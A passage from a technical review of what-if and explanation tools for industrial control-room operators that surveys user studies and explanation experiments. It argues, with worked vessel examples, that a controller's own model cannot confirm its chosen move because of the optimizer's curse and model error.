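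With so few people, these counts are weak evidence. If operators in general were evenly split on the combined explanation, a sample of five would still include four or more who favoured it about a fifth of the time. The survey also recorded operators' opinions of what helped, but didn't test whether the adjustments they had in mind would have worked.

Some of the sensor labels were also wrong. Zhang and colleagues discovered this too late to correct it, so they warned the participants and asked them to treat the prototype as a mock-up. Operators who reason from knowledge of the plant can't diagnose much from a chart labelled with the wrong sensor. The answers to the sample problem are therefore weak evidence of how well the tool supports diagnosis.

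How the operators used the screen may be better evidence than their ratings. Nearly all used the comparison panel extensively, and some were dissatisfied when a past episode didn't closely match the present readings. They wanted to know when each episode happened, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening at the time.

### Choosing among prepared options

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions in its control room. It recommends ways to prevent power lines from overloading within the next 24 hours, usually by changing how lines connect at substations. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight senior operators who use it.

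The operator chooses the day and the version of the forecast data. A table shows what will happen under the default strategy, including the hours in which lines are overloaded. The operator can add other strategies that the software proposes, compare their results, look up the load on individual lines and open a drawing of the required switching actions. The operator makes the decision and carries it out.

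Of the tools here that operators are known to have tested, this comes closest to a what-if tool, because it shows the consequences of several courses of action under the same forecast. But once operators have chosen the data, they can only choose how to view existing results. For the vessel, such a tool might offer valve openings of 2%, 3% and 4.5%, but not the option of opening the valve by 2% now and deciding about the rest in half an hour.

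Viebahn and colleagues took each of the eight operators through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two needed help only with the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often. Three of the operators then worked freely on a few larger tasks and rated the tool. Its average usability score was 91.7 out of 100, and its workload score was zero, the lowest possible.

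Two of those three were chosen because they did so well on the small tasks, to keep unfamiliarity with the tool from affecting the ratings. That makes sense for measuring how the tool suits a practised user, but the scores are probably higher than a typical user would give. The workload score also comes from calm sessions with one operator at a time, so it can't be applied to a shift with several problems at once.

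The researchers also recorded the steps the three operators took and compared them with the 20-step sequence the designers expected. The match was perfect by their measure, apart from small variations when operators skipped the drawing because they already knew which switches to use. This shows that the operators used the screen as its designers intended, but an operator can follow every expected step and still choose a poor strategy.

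The designers hope that offering several options, with evidence for and against each, will stop operators from trusting the software too much or too little. The test could not show whether this works, because it included no cases where the software's proposals were poor. The operators' trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69 out of 100, and Viebahn and colleagues leave open whether using the tool would raise it.

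This study comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on AI for critical infrastructure. Later releases of GridOptions may include more extensive collaboration between operator and software. In the refining industry, Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The company promises quicker and better-informed decisions, but this is a vendor's claim, not a test result.

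### What a what-if screen needs

None of these studies compared two designs of a what-if screen, so any list of requirements is partly inference. But four requirements follow fairly directly from how operators work and from what went wrong or worried people in the tests.

**An answer before the decision is due.** The operator has to enter the question, run the simulation, read the result and make the move in the time available. When the frozen vessel meets a warmer feed and the steam takes three minutes to act, that time is about four minutes. The hydrogen-network simulations of Galan and colleagues took up to 40 seconds on average, which would leave a little over three minutes for the other steps. Typing in several valve positions and a disturbance could easily take that long. It would help if the tool opened with the present state and the controller's plan already filled in, so that the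 operator had to change only one number.

A countdown like the one in COSS could appear next to the query to show the operator whether there is time for another run. Early detection helps even more, because if software finds a leak 26 minutes before the first alarm, the crew can compare several responses without rushing. GridOptions avoids most of the time pressure by working on problems that are still hours away.

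The turbine operators at Idaho strongly preferred trends to numbers, and the mill operators already put past and present readings on a single chart. A what-if tool can likewise plot the controller's predicted path and the operator's predicted path together.

Some of the Idaho operators wanted to set the axis limits on small charts that scaled themselves automatically. At the vessel, the +2% and +4.5% paths have the same shape because one is a multiple of the other, so they would look identical on separate charts that each scale to fit their own data. Plotting both on one chart with a line at 90 °C makes the difference between 84 °C and 89 °C obvious.

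A shared plot could also help operators learn from their habits. Krebsbach and Musliner describe a procedure for closing a valve gradually over half an hour. An operator who finds this tedious may close it in two large steps a few minutes apart, since the valve ends up closed either way. Hours later, after stabilising the plant, the operator may not realise that this shortcut caused the upset. Simulating both ways of closing the valve would show the difference beforehand, provided the model includes the fast effects that make the shortcut harmful.

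A large controller has too many variables for one plot, and a second predicted future would add another line for each. The tool could plot only the variables whose two predicted paths differ noticeably or that come near a limit, and keep the rest one click away. The mill prototype also had trouble showing variables with different units on one chart, so separate panels with a shared time axis may be easier to read.

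**A warning when the plant has changed since the query.** Suppose the vessel is steady at 80 °C and the tool predicts that opening the valve by 4.5% will take it to 89 °C. Before the operator moves the valve, a feed arrives that will eventually add 2 °C. The screen still shows 89 °C, but the same move would now take the vessel to 91 °C, above the limit.

The tool can catch this by comparing new readings with the predicted path. With a tolerance of half a degree, it can mark the answer as out of date when the thermometer passes 80.5 °C, after 2.9 minutes, and offer to run it again. A tighter tolerance gives earlier warnings but also more false ones. The Idaho operators asked for a delay before each new fault message because they feared a flood of alarms, and they would probably have the same worry about a what-if screen that kept marking its answers as out of date.

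The tool has to track limits, setpoints and which loops are switched on, as well as temperature. If a colleague lowers the vessel's limit to 85 °C, the temperature reading doesn't change, but the controller's plan changes at once. Each answer therefore needs to include the time of the data it started from. GridOptions has operators choose the version of the data at the start, which at least makes them aware that there is more than one.

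Ulrich and colleagues built a simple safeguard against a related failure into the first COSS prototype. A green circle on the screen blinks continuously and freezes if the software stops working. A what-if tool could use the same indicator to show that the software is running, but it would not show whether an old answer still applies.

**The sandbox should be impossible to mistake for the live display.** An operator who mistakes the live display for the sandbox may try +6% on the real valve and send the vessel towards 92 °C. An operator who mistakes the sandbox for the live display may close a simulated valve and turn to something else while the real one stays open. This second mistake is easy to overlook because the simulated temperature falls as the operator expects.

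A sandbox that cannot send commands prevents the first mistake only while the operator is actually in the sandbox. If the live controls look the same, the operator can still confuse the two. The crews in Idaho were already anxious about pressing touchscreen buttons by accident, and suggested requiring confirmation for some actions. They also wanted overview displays to be for monitoring only. For a what-if tool, this suggests a separate screen or window in a fixed place, and a deliberate step to transfer a tested move to the live controls, with the real valve's current position shown beside the tested one.

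Operators may object to a simulation that is marked by muted colours. The 2017 report by Ulrich and colleagues describes a display that stayed grey unless something needed attention. The operators strongly disliked it and wanted the familiar red and green for valves. A simulation in the usual colours needs some other mark, such as a border and a permanent label.

The label has to be legible from wherever people will read it. A supervisor across the room, for example, should be able to tell that a falling temperature on a colleague's screen is only a simulation. The Idaho team sized its lettering according to NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces. The letters are at least 16 minutes of arc high as seen by the operator, which is about 23 millimetres at a distance of 5 metres.

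### Plant outcomes and takeovers

These studies collected opinions, usability scores, completed tasks and a few detection times. They did not measure whether a plant ran better because operators had the tool, for example through fewer shutdowns, less time outside limits or lower steam use. They also did not measure whether operators took over from a controller at better moments or with less disturbance afterwards.

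Takeovers would be a demanding test because they often happen when the plant is already disturbed and close to its limits. Krebsbach and Musliner describe how hundreds of alarms can go off within seconds in a major refinery incident. An operator who finds a what-if screen easy to use in a quiet session may not open it at all in those conditions.

These interfaces are hard to test partly because licensed operators are scarce and expensive to bring into a study, and researchers can't upset a real plant on purpose. The Idaho team planned in its 2015 report to evaluate operator performance quantitatively, but too few crews came in 2016 and 2017 for that.

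Ranjan and Kaisare built a simulated plant to measure the difficulties operators have with an MPC, because they found few studies that quantify them. The plant has two reactors and a separator, and its MPC sets target temperatures that simpler control loops follow. The researchers can introduce faults, record every keystroke and mouse movement, and add eye trackers or brain-activity sensors.

On such a testbed, half the operators could use a what-if tool and half could use the ordinary screens. Both groups would face the same upsets, including some in which the tool's forecast is wrong. The comparison would cover the vessel's peak temperature, the minutes it spent above 90 °C and the earnings lost when operators took over from a controller that was handling the upset well. Researchers have run controlled comparisons of decisions with and without explanations, but mostly in laboratories with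 people who don't operate plants.

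## Do contrastive answers improve decisions?

Experiments on contrastive answers measure four different outcomes:

- liking the answer, which includes finding it satisfying and trusting the controller more
- predicting the controller, for example knowing what it will do when the feed gets warmer
- deciding better, so that the steam-heated vessel earns more or stays within its limit more often
- knowing when to reject, which means accepting the planned +4.5% when it is sound and refusing it when, say, the thermometer has drifted

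Researchers can use a questionnaire to measure whether people like contrastive answers, and a quiz to measure whether people can predict what the AI system will do. To measure whether people make better decisions, they need a task with a known best answer. To measure whether people reject bad advice, they also need an AI system that is sometimes wrong, which few of these studies have. Researchers recruited most of the participants online.

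### Liking and trust

Contrastive answers leave out a lot, so we might expect people to prefer them. Winikoff (2026) tested this with 104 people in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. (BDI agents, named for belief, desire and intention, choose actions from explicit goals and conditions.) Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group got every reason for the system's action, another got only the reasons that distinguished that action from an alternative, and a third got no explanation.

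The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But the group without explanations fell in between, and its trust didn't differ significantly from that of either group. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. The difference in trust may therefore be due more to the drawbacks of long explanations than to the benefits of contrast.

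All the participants then compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one scenario the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer explained why it hadn't tossed the pancake instead, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects that people had not considered tossing it, so the answer didn't match what they expected.

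Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so the study can't show whether a contrastive answer would also raise trust in a system that was making a mistake.

### Predicting the controller

An earlier experiment found that "why not" answers helped people predict what a learned policy would do. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, had 120 people watch a policy play StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. In five short clips, participants could choose an action from a menu and ask why the policy did or didn't take it. The answers came from a causal graph that linked each action to its effects and eventually to the reward. An example answer is that the policy built supply depots instead of barracks because it needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

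Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the next action. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one. The group with causal answers averaged 10.9 points out of 16, compared with 8.5 for the group without explanations. A third group, which learned only which variables an action was likely to increase, averaged 9.0.

Explanations raised scores by 2.4 points over no explanation, or a little more than one extra correct prediction out of eight, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 4.3 points. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people seem to have learned very little from watching alone. Trust didn't change significantly. Participants could ask "why" as well as "why not", so the study can't separate the effect of the contrast from that of a causal explanation.

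A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added to each answer the later action that the current one makes possible. People often mention such actions when they explain a policy in their own words. In a test with 90 participants and three scenarios, these answers also did better than two simpler kinds of explanation. They might suit an MPC, which often makes a move now to leave room for another one later.

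In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested whether people could work out what a policy had been trained to do. They trained three policies to drive a simulated car on a motorway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to judge which of two rewards carried more weight in each policy. One group saw a video of the car's path alongside the path it would have taken after the policy's second-choice action. Another saw bars showing the expected amount of each reward, and a third saw both.

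In the first study, 115 people were divided between these three groups and one that saw only clips of the driving. The results were:

| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Driving clips only | 31% |
| Video of both paths | 42% |
| Reward bars | 45% |
| Video and bars together | 64% |

A second study, in which 49 people used all three kinds of explanation, gave similar scores of 40%, 48% and 63%. It's better to compare these scores with one another than with chance. Guessing would get 50% on a question with two answers, yet Amitai and colleagues describe the video and the bars as each better than chance.

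The result supports giving an operator both the video, which shows consequences, and the bars, which show reasons. At the vessel, the display would plot both paths and state the €50 an hour lost by taking the cooler one. But in the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last and 57% ranked the video first, although the video's scores were the lowest of the three. A designer who chose between these displays by asking users would probably have picked the least informative one.

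Contrastive answers can also take more effort to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) explained a policy for moving through a maze with a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. Participants had memorised a simple rule, presented as the strategy of a player named Alice. The complete version of the tree always gave the move, while the contrastive version gave it only where the policy differed from Alice's rule and showed "same as Alice" everywhere else.

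Participants had to predict the policy's move at a marked point. Of 87 people, 36 failed the practice questions, leaving 51. Each of the 51 used both kinds of tree in four combinations of size. Small trees had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten.

When the contrastive tree was large, participants answered faster with the complete tree, whatever the size of the complete tree. The test statistics suggest a difference of roughly half a standard deviation in both cases. When both trees were small, participants were again faster with the complete tree, but the difference just missed statistical significance. When only the contrastive tree was small, they took about the same time with each. Participants also found complete trees easier whenever those were small.

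Complete explanations had an advantage in speed and effort, but accuracy didn't differ significantly. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations may be tiring because people have to keep the other rule in mind. This may apply less to operators, who know their own habits far better than a rule learned minutes earlier, and the trees in the study explained a whole policy rather than one move. Still, the result is a reason to show the operator's alternative on the screen instead of relying on their memory.

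### Deciding better

People can understand a policy better without making better decisions about it. In *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber and colleagues, 2023), participants saw pictures of changed situations in which a policy would have acted differently. The pictures helped them recognise the strategies of different policies, but not choose the right policy for a given job. Participants weren't satisfied with the explanations.

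Explanations can also improve people's judgments without helping them predict the AI's output. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimated prices with the help of an AI system's prediction. Those who got counterfactual explanations in the form of intervals judged the true price better than those who got no explanation, but they were no better at predicting the AI's output. Results didn't differ significantly between the kinds of explanation, so the study doesn't establish that intervals are the best form.

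The largest experiment also tested what people could do afterwards without help. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters, such as a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone.

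One group got no help. Another got the AI's suggestion and all the reasons for it, which Buçinca and colleagues call a unilateral explanation. A third group got a contrastive explanation, which compared the suggestion with the choice most people would probably make, as predicted by a model trained on earlier participants' answers. For the retiree, the AI suggested pilates, and the explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which builds more muscle but does less for flexibility. A fourth group saw the suggestion compared with a random exercise, and a fifth saw it compared with their own choice, which they had to enter first.

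On the last five questions, after adjusting for how well people did at the start, the groups got these results:

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% |

The difference between 47% and 39% is about 0.4 of a question out of five, or 0.35 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.11 to 0.60. People made this modest gain in skill without extra practice. Contrasts with a random choice worked slightly less well than contrasts with a likely one, but the difference was not clearly significant.

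With the AI's help, however, the contrastive group decided no better than the unilateral group, getting 56% of answers right compared with 58%. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 questions, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 71%. Both groups did much better than people without help, who got about 30% right, but they rejected many good suggestions.

The effect on skill may be more valuable for an operator who might have to take over from an MPC. The exercise study tested people only minutes after they used the AI, so it can't show whether the gain would last for months.

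### Knowing when to reject

On the four questions where the AI was wrong, people with AI support got 14% right, which is what random guessing among seven exercises would give, while people on their own got 29%. The contrastive and unilateral groups each gave the AI's wrong answer 58% of the time, so contrast had improved people's skill without making them better at catching the AI's errors.

The design of the experiment partly explains this. The AI's wrong suggestion was always the exercise that untrained people were most likely to choose, so some participants would have picked it anyway. It was then compared with another wrong answer, usually a worse one. Buçinca and colleagues think people settled for the better of two bad choices. Their experiment doesn't show what would happen if the comparison included the right answer.

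The same could happen at the vessel. Suppose the thermometer reads 2 °C too low, and the operator compares the controller's +4.5% with +6%. The tool shows the temperature settling at 89 °C or 92 °C, so +4.5% looks like the cautious choice. The two moves would actually lead to 91 °C and 94 °C, both above the limit. Adding +2% to the comparison would at least show the operator a safe move.

Counting refusals doesn't show how well operators judge moves, because an operator who refused every move would also catch every bad one. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) addresses this by reporting two rates. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. One rate covers cases where the AI was right and the participant was wrong, and the other covers the reverse. Ideally, participants would always switch in the first case and never in the second.

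People with experience of AI switched to the correct suggestion in 47.1% of such cases and to the wrong one in 32.3%. For people without experience, the figures were 51.0% and 40.2%. The experienced group was a little better at telling good suggestions from bad ones (a gap of about 15 percentage points, against 11), but it also ignored more good advice. Neither group came close to the ideal. These figures combine several types of explanation, so they show how hard the task is but not how much contrastive explanations help.

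### Does asking your own question help?

In most of these experiments, the researchers or the software chose the alternative. A what-if tool lets the operator choose it. There is a good argument that this keeps the operator's judgement active, because the operator has to form a view of what the plant needs before entering +2%. The answer then addresses the exact point where the operator's move differs from the controller's, which is where there is most to learn.

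Two studies are consistent with this argument, but neither shows that people made better decisions. In *WhatIf* (2026), policy planners used a large simulation to explore alternatives together and question unexpected behaviour, rather than to find one best plan. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) reports encouraging results from a small trial of a tool that answers users' questions about the trade-offs in a plan.

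The exercise experiment tested part of the argument more directly, with disappointing results. Participants who entered their own choice before the AI responded learned no more than those who saw a predicted choice, and they gave the AI's wrong answers just as often (59%). Earlier research had found that deciding first makes people less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the contrast cancelled this benefit because people find an explanation of why their own choice is worse especially persuasive. Participants who entered their own choice first also felt less competent and less free to choose.

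Unlike users of a what-if tool, the participants received one criticism of their answer and couldn't try another alternative. But in the StarCraft study, where people could ask as many questions as they liked, those who asked more did not predict the policy significantly better.

There is also older evidence that what-if tools make people overconfident. *What-if analysis and the illusion of control* (Davis, Kottemann and Remus, 1991) reports a simulated production-scheduling task in which what-if analysis improved the performance of about half the participants and worsened that of the rest. All but one of them believed it had helped. Many still believed this after seeing results that showed the opposite.

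Davis, Kotteman and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis*, proposed two explanations. Entering scenarios may give people a sense of control over the outcome, as throwing the dice themselves can. Or seeing many simulated successes may make success easier to imagine, and so seem more likely. They planned an experiment to separate the two by varying who entered the scenarios and who saw the results, but the paper contains no findings.

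Kahai, Solieri and Felo, in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, later found support for the first explanation. People who helped build a decision model and enter its data had inflated expectations of success. Higher expectations went with a better mood, more satisfaction and less desire to think further before deciding. This is a serious problem for the argument that asking questions keeps judgement active, because the effort of asking may lead people to stop thinking.

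Suppose the vessel's operator simulates eight openings between 1% and 4.5%, and all of them settle below 90 °C. The operator may feel much surer than after one run. But if none of the runs includes a warmer feed, the operator has learned nothing about the disturbance most likely to push the vessel over its limit. Eight runs of one opening with different feeds would have been more useful.

Both arguments can be right, since comparing alternatives may teach an operator how the plant works and also make them too confident about today's decision. The evidence for overconfidence is older and comes from business tasks, but it involves real what-if tools, while the evidence for learning comes from explanations of a recommendation.

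### From the laboratory to the control room

The recent study closest to a control room is *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), in which four experienced deck officers were asked to accept or decline manoeuvres proposed by an MPC for ship collision avoidance. The MPC simulates a set of changes in speed and course and picks the one with the lowest cost. The screen compared the chosen path with the original route and one alternative, and stated the chosen path's biggest advantage, such as a greater distance from another ship.

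The officers rated the comparisons highly, but were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide. All four accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single ship. In one of the encounters with two ships, three declined the proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and then make a manoeuvre that breaks a collision-avoidance rule. One officer said the contrast had made it easier to accept the proposal in that encounter.

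That could be a success for the explanation or a case of overreliance. The study can't distinguish between the two because it had no group without explanations and no agreed right answer. It does show that experts may reject a move for reasons outside the controller's model. For example, the MPC couldn't radio another ship, just as a plant controller can't phone the upstream unit to ask about its feed.

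Although the officers could pause and rewind the video, they reported that the explanations added to their workload. One ignored them in a simple encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. These reports and the slower responses in the maze study suggest that a tool should plot the two paths first and give the reasons only when the operator asks for them. None of these experiments put people under the time pressure of a plant upset, so they can't show whether operators would read the reasons during one.

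**Expertise.** People choosing exercises got about 30% right on their own, so a good explanation could teach them a lot. An experienced operator already knows that more steam heats the vessel, and would gain more from a comparison that showed an unfamiliar link, such as a limit on a downstream column. Buçinca and colleagues note that experts often rely on AI much as other people do, but that nobody knows whether they would learn from it in the same way. The finding on overreliance is therefore more likely to apply to operators than the gain in skill.

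One of the deck officers expected contrasts to be most useful on large ships, where slow response makes a poor choice harder to correct. Many plants have the same problem. A process vessel that takes half an hour to settle also gives the operator time to compare alternatives, at least when nothing urgent is happening.

But slow response makes it harder to learn from mistakes. People in a laboratory can find out within seconds whether they were right, whereas the result of a move in a plant may not appear until the controller has made many others and the feed has changed. An operator may therefore never discover that a simulation was misleading. The participants in the scheduling task kept their false beliefs even with much clearer feedback.

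Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the system could propose a first option for the user to change. This also seems sensible for a control room. The likely human choice worked well as the alternative in the exercise study, and a tool could use past shifts to predict what operators usually do. But an operator may have an unusual reason for disagreeing, which such a prediction would probably miss.

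## Why the controller's own model cannot confirm its choice

Suppose a what-if tool predicts that opening the steam valve by 2% would earn €50 an hour less than the controller's 4.5%. If the tool runs on the controller's own model, it would have ranked the controller's move higher whether or not that move was better for the plant, so the operator can't treat the result as a second opinion.

The argument has four steps:

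1. The controller picks the move with the best score. The score depends on the plant model, the objective (earnings minus penalties for breaking limits) and the state estimate.
2. The tool scores the operator's alternative with the same model, objective and state estimate.
3. If the controller really found the best-scoring move, no alternative open to it can score higher.
4. The controller's move therefore wins the comparison even when the model is badly wrong, so its win is no evidence that the move is best in the plant.

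Step 3 is true by definition because the optimiser chooses the move with the lowest J. The loss from forcing it to use an alternative, J(alternative) − J(chosen), therefore cannot be negative. Step 4 follows because an observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Here the chosen move is certain to win whether or not the claim is true. An operator who was 70% sure of the controller's move before the comparison has no reason to be surer afterwards.

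The two scores must also be comparable in other ways. If the tool simulates further ahead than the controller, or uses newer readings or different assumptions about later moves, the alternative may score better than the controller's choice.

### When 1% of steam adds 3 °C

Suppose each extra 1% of steam really adds 3 °C, while the controller and the tool both still use 2 °C. Each score below is €10 an hour for each degree gained, minus the penalty of €100 an hour for each degree above the 89 °C target.

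| | Controller's move (+4.5%) | Operator's alternative (+2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final temperature in the tool | 89.0 °C | 84.0 °C |
| Final temperature in the plant | 93.5 °C | 86.0 °C |
| Score in the tool | €90 an hour | €40 an hour |
| Score in the plant | −€315 an hour | €60 an hour |

The alternative is better by €375 an hour under the controller's own objective, but the tool shows it as worse by €50. The screen looks the same as it would if the model were right. Running the query for longer wouldn't help, because the tool would use the same wrong gain. The best move would be +3%, which takes the real vessel to 89 °C, so the operator's move isn't the best one either.

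These figures assume that the valve stays where the first move put it. If the controller keeps running, the outcome is much milder because the controller corrects its predictions with each new measurement. In this vessel, it gradually closes the valve from +4.5% to +3%, and the temperature settles at 89 °C without passing the limit. This correction depends on the thermometer, which provides information from the plant. The full error appears if someone switches the controller off or holds the valve in place.

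An error in the state estimate can be harder to correct. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too low, a running controller will bring the reading to 89 °C and the vessel to 91 °C, and the tool's predictions will match the controller's throughout.

The controller's objective can also be wrong even when its plant model is right. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots whose planner tries many action sequences and favours those with high scores. The planner used the true physics, but its objective, which produced the scores, was a network trained on people's judgements of which of two clips showed better behaviour. In a drawer-opening task with 300 human judgements, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs when the planner favoured high scores only weakly, and in none of 20 when it favoured them more strongly. Across the main tasks, favouring high scores more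 strongly cut the true result by up to 76%, although the learned objectives agreed with 75% to 97% of the judgements held back from training. A what-if tool with the same objective would have given higher scores to the plans that left the drawer shut.

### How often a model and a plant disagree

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) generalizes the vessel example. It calls two models exploitable if one ranks control rule A above rule B and the other ranks B above A. In the vessel example, the tool's model ranks +4.5% first, but +2% performs best in the plant.

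The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when there are many rules to choose from. If a set includes every small variation of some rule, the model and the plant either rank the whole set identically or rank at least one pair in opposite order. (The proof excludes cases where the model or the plant scores all the rules the same.) This remains true if the set contains only rules that score close to the best.

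For an operator this proves less than it seems to, because the reversed pair may not be the one on the screen, and the two rules may differ by a few cents. The paper therefore also limits how large a reversal can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest gap between the model's and the plant's probabilities for what happens next. If H is the number of steps that effectively count towards the score, the model and the plant cannot both prefer opposite rules by more than about

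δ × H².

With δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 out of a possible total of 10 over 10 steps, and 10 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps. So a model that predicts each step very well can still allow a sizeable reversal over a long run. The proofs cover systems with a finite number of states and actions, so they don't apply directly to a valve that can take any position.

### The advantage that comes from choosing

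Even a model that is right on average will tend to overestimate how well the move it selects will work. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces the paper's main examples in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose ten moves are worth the same in the plant, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The controller picks the move with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favor. On average, the model overestimates that move's value by 1.54.

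The ten errors average zero, so the other nine must be too low by an average of 1.54 ÷ 9, or 0.17. If the tool compares the chosen move with one of the other nine, picked at random, it will therefore show an average advantage of 1.71, although the true advantage is zero.

| Moves considered | How much better the chosen move looks than it is | Its apparent lead over a random rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
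| 3 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.71 |

If the errors in predicted earnings have a standard deviation of €20 an hour, the top-ranked of ten equally good moves would appear to earn, on average, €34 an hour more than the mean of the other nine.

The proof is short. Let C be the chosen move and B the move that is truly best, which may be the same one. Then

estimate(C) − true(C) ≥ estimate(C) − true(B) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B).

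The first inequality holds because B is truly at least as good as C, and the second because C has the highest estimate. If the model is right on average about each move, the last expression averages zero. On average, the model therefore overestimates the chosen move or, at best, estimates it correctly. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same bias for decisions that minimise an average cost over past data, even when those decisions don't come from a short list.

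The bias affects the estimate more than the choice. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the optimiser isn't necessarily making bad decisions. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise separates the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss caused by picking the wrong winner. If the operator has no reason to trust one estimate more than another, the move with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but the operator should expect it to deliver less than the screen shows.

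The curse is weaker when the moves' true values differ. Suppose three moves have true values one standard deviation apart. On average, the chosen move then looks 0.54 better than it is, and it is the best of the three 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The 2006 paper gave much smaller overestimates, 0.22 and 0.05, because of an error in its simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) published the right figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, but Ben-Haim's notes still show the old ones.

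Shared errors also weaken the effect. If a mistake raises or lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Valve openings of 4.4% and 4.5% will also have almost the same error, so when an MPC compares hundreds of openings, their errors aren't all independent. The figure of 1.54 illustrates the effect and isn't an estimate for a real controller.

However, an error that shifts both predicted temperatures equally can change the two scores by different amounts. Suppose the tool misses a warmer feed that adds 2 °C to both paths. The vessel then ends at 91 °C with the controller's move and 86 °C with the operator's, and the true scores are −€90 and €60. The controller's move loses so much because the controller aimed right at the target, where the penalty begins.

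For the same reason, the vessel's controller can overestimate what a move will earn even when it isn't choosing between random errors. Suppose the true gain is equally likely to be 1 °C or 3 °C per percent, so the model's 2 °C is right on average. The +2% move then earns €20 or €60, which averages to the predicted €40. The +4.5% move earns €45 or loses €315, an average loss of €135, although the tool predicted it would earn €90.

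### Can the size of the win count as evidence?

A large lead is more convincing than a small one if the errors are known to be small. Bakshi and Bose calculate that, among ten moves, the chosen move's true lead over the average is at least its displayed lead minus three times the standard deviation of the errors across the ten. The worst case occurs when the model greatly overestimates the chosen move and slightly underestimates each of the other nine. With a standard deviation of €20 an hour, a displayed lead over the average of more than €60 an hour would guarantee that the chosen move is better than average.

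The spread has to be estimated from something other than the scores. Bakshi and Bose used 100 pairs of plans ranked by their true results, and this made the planner the safest of those they tested. In real use, a person would have to rank the pairs, and the method couldn't detect a bias that the person shares with the learned objective.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to mix each estimate with what the decision maker expected beforehand, giving less weight to less reliable estimates:

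adjusted value = prior value + s² ÷ (s² + e²) × (estimate − prior value).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values around the prior value, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Suppose moves like these usually earn about €40 an hour, with s = €20. The plant has often run at 84 °C, so the estimate for +2% is reliable. It has rarely run at 89 °C, so e for the controller's move is €40. The adjusted value of that move falls from €90 to €50, while the +2% alternative stays at €40, so the lead shrinks from €50 to €10. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know where to get the probabilities. For a plant, they would have to come from operating records or experience.

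Fitting a second model to fresh data removes some of the bias, but not if both models have the same wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that resembles a plant with a limit. A result improves steadily as a treatment increases, then collapses to zero near the maximum. If the collapse takes up the last 1% of the range, a straight line fits the data well, with a typical error of about 6% of the best possible result. But the line is highest at full treatment, so an optimiser chooses full treatment, where the line predicts 99.5% of the best possible result and the actual result is zero. More data of the same kind would produce the same line.

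They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data constructed so that no assignment rule could do better than chance. The usual evaluation method still showed employment gains of around 60%. Of 53 papers in *Management Science* that evaluated a decision rule with a model, 35 used exactly the same model that had produced the rule. Those rules cover whole populations, but a what-if tool that shares the controller's model evaluates a single move the same way.

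### How optimistic planners turn out to be

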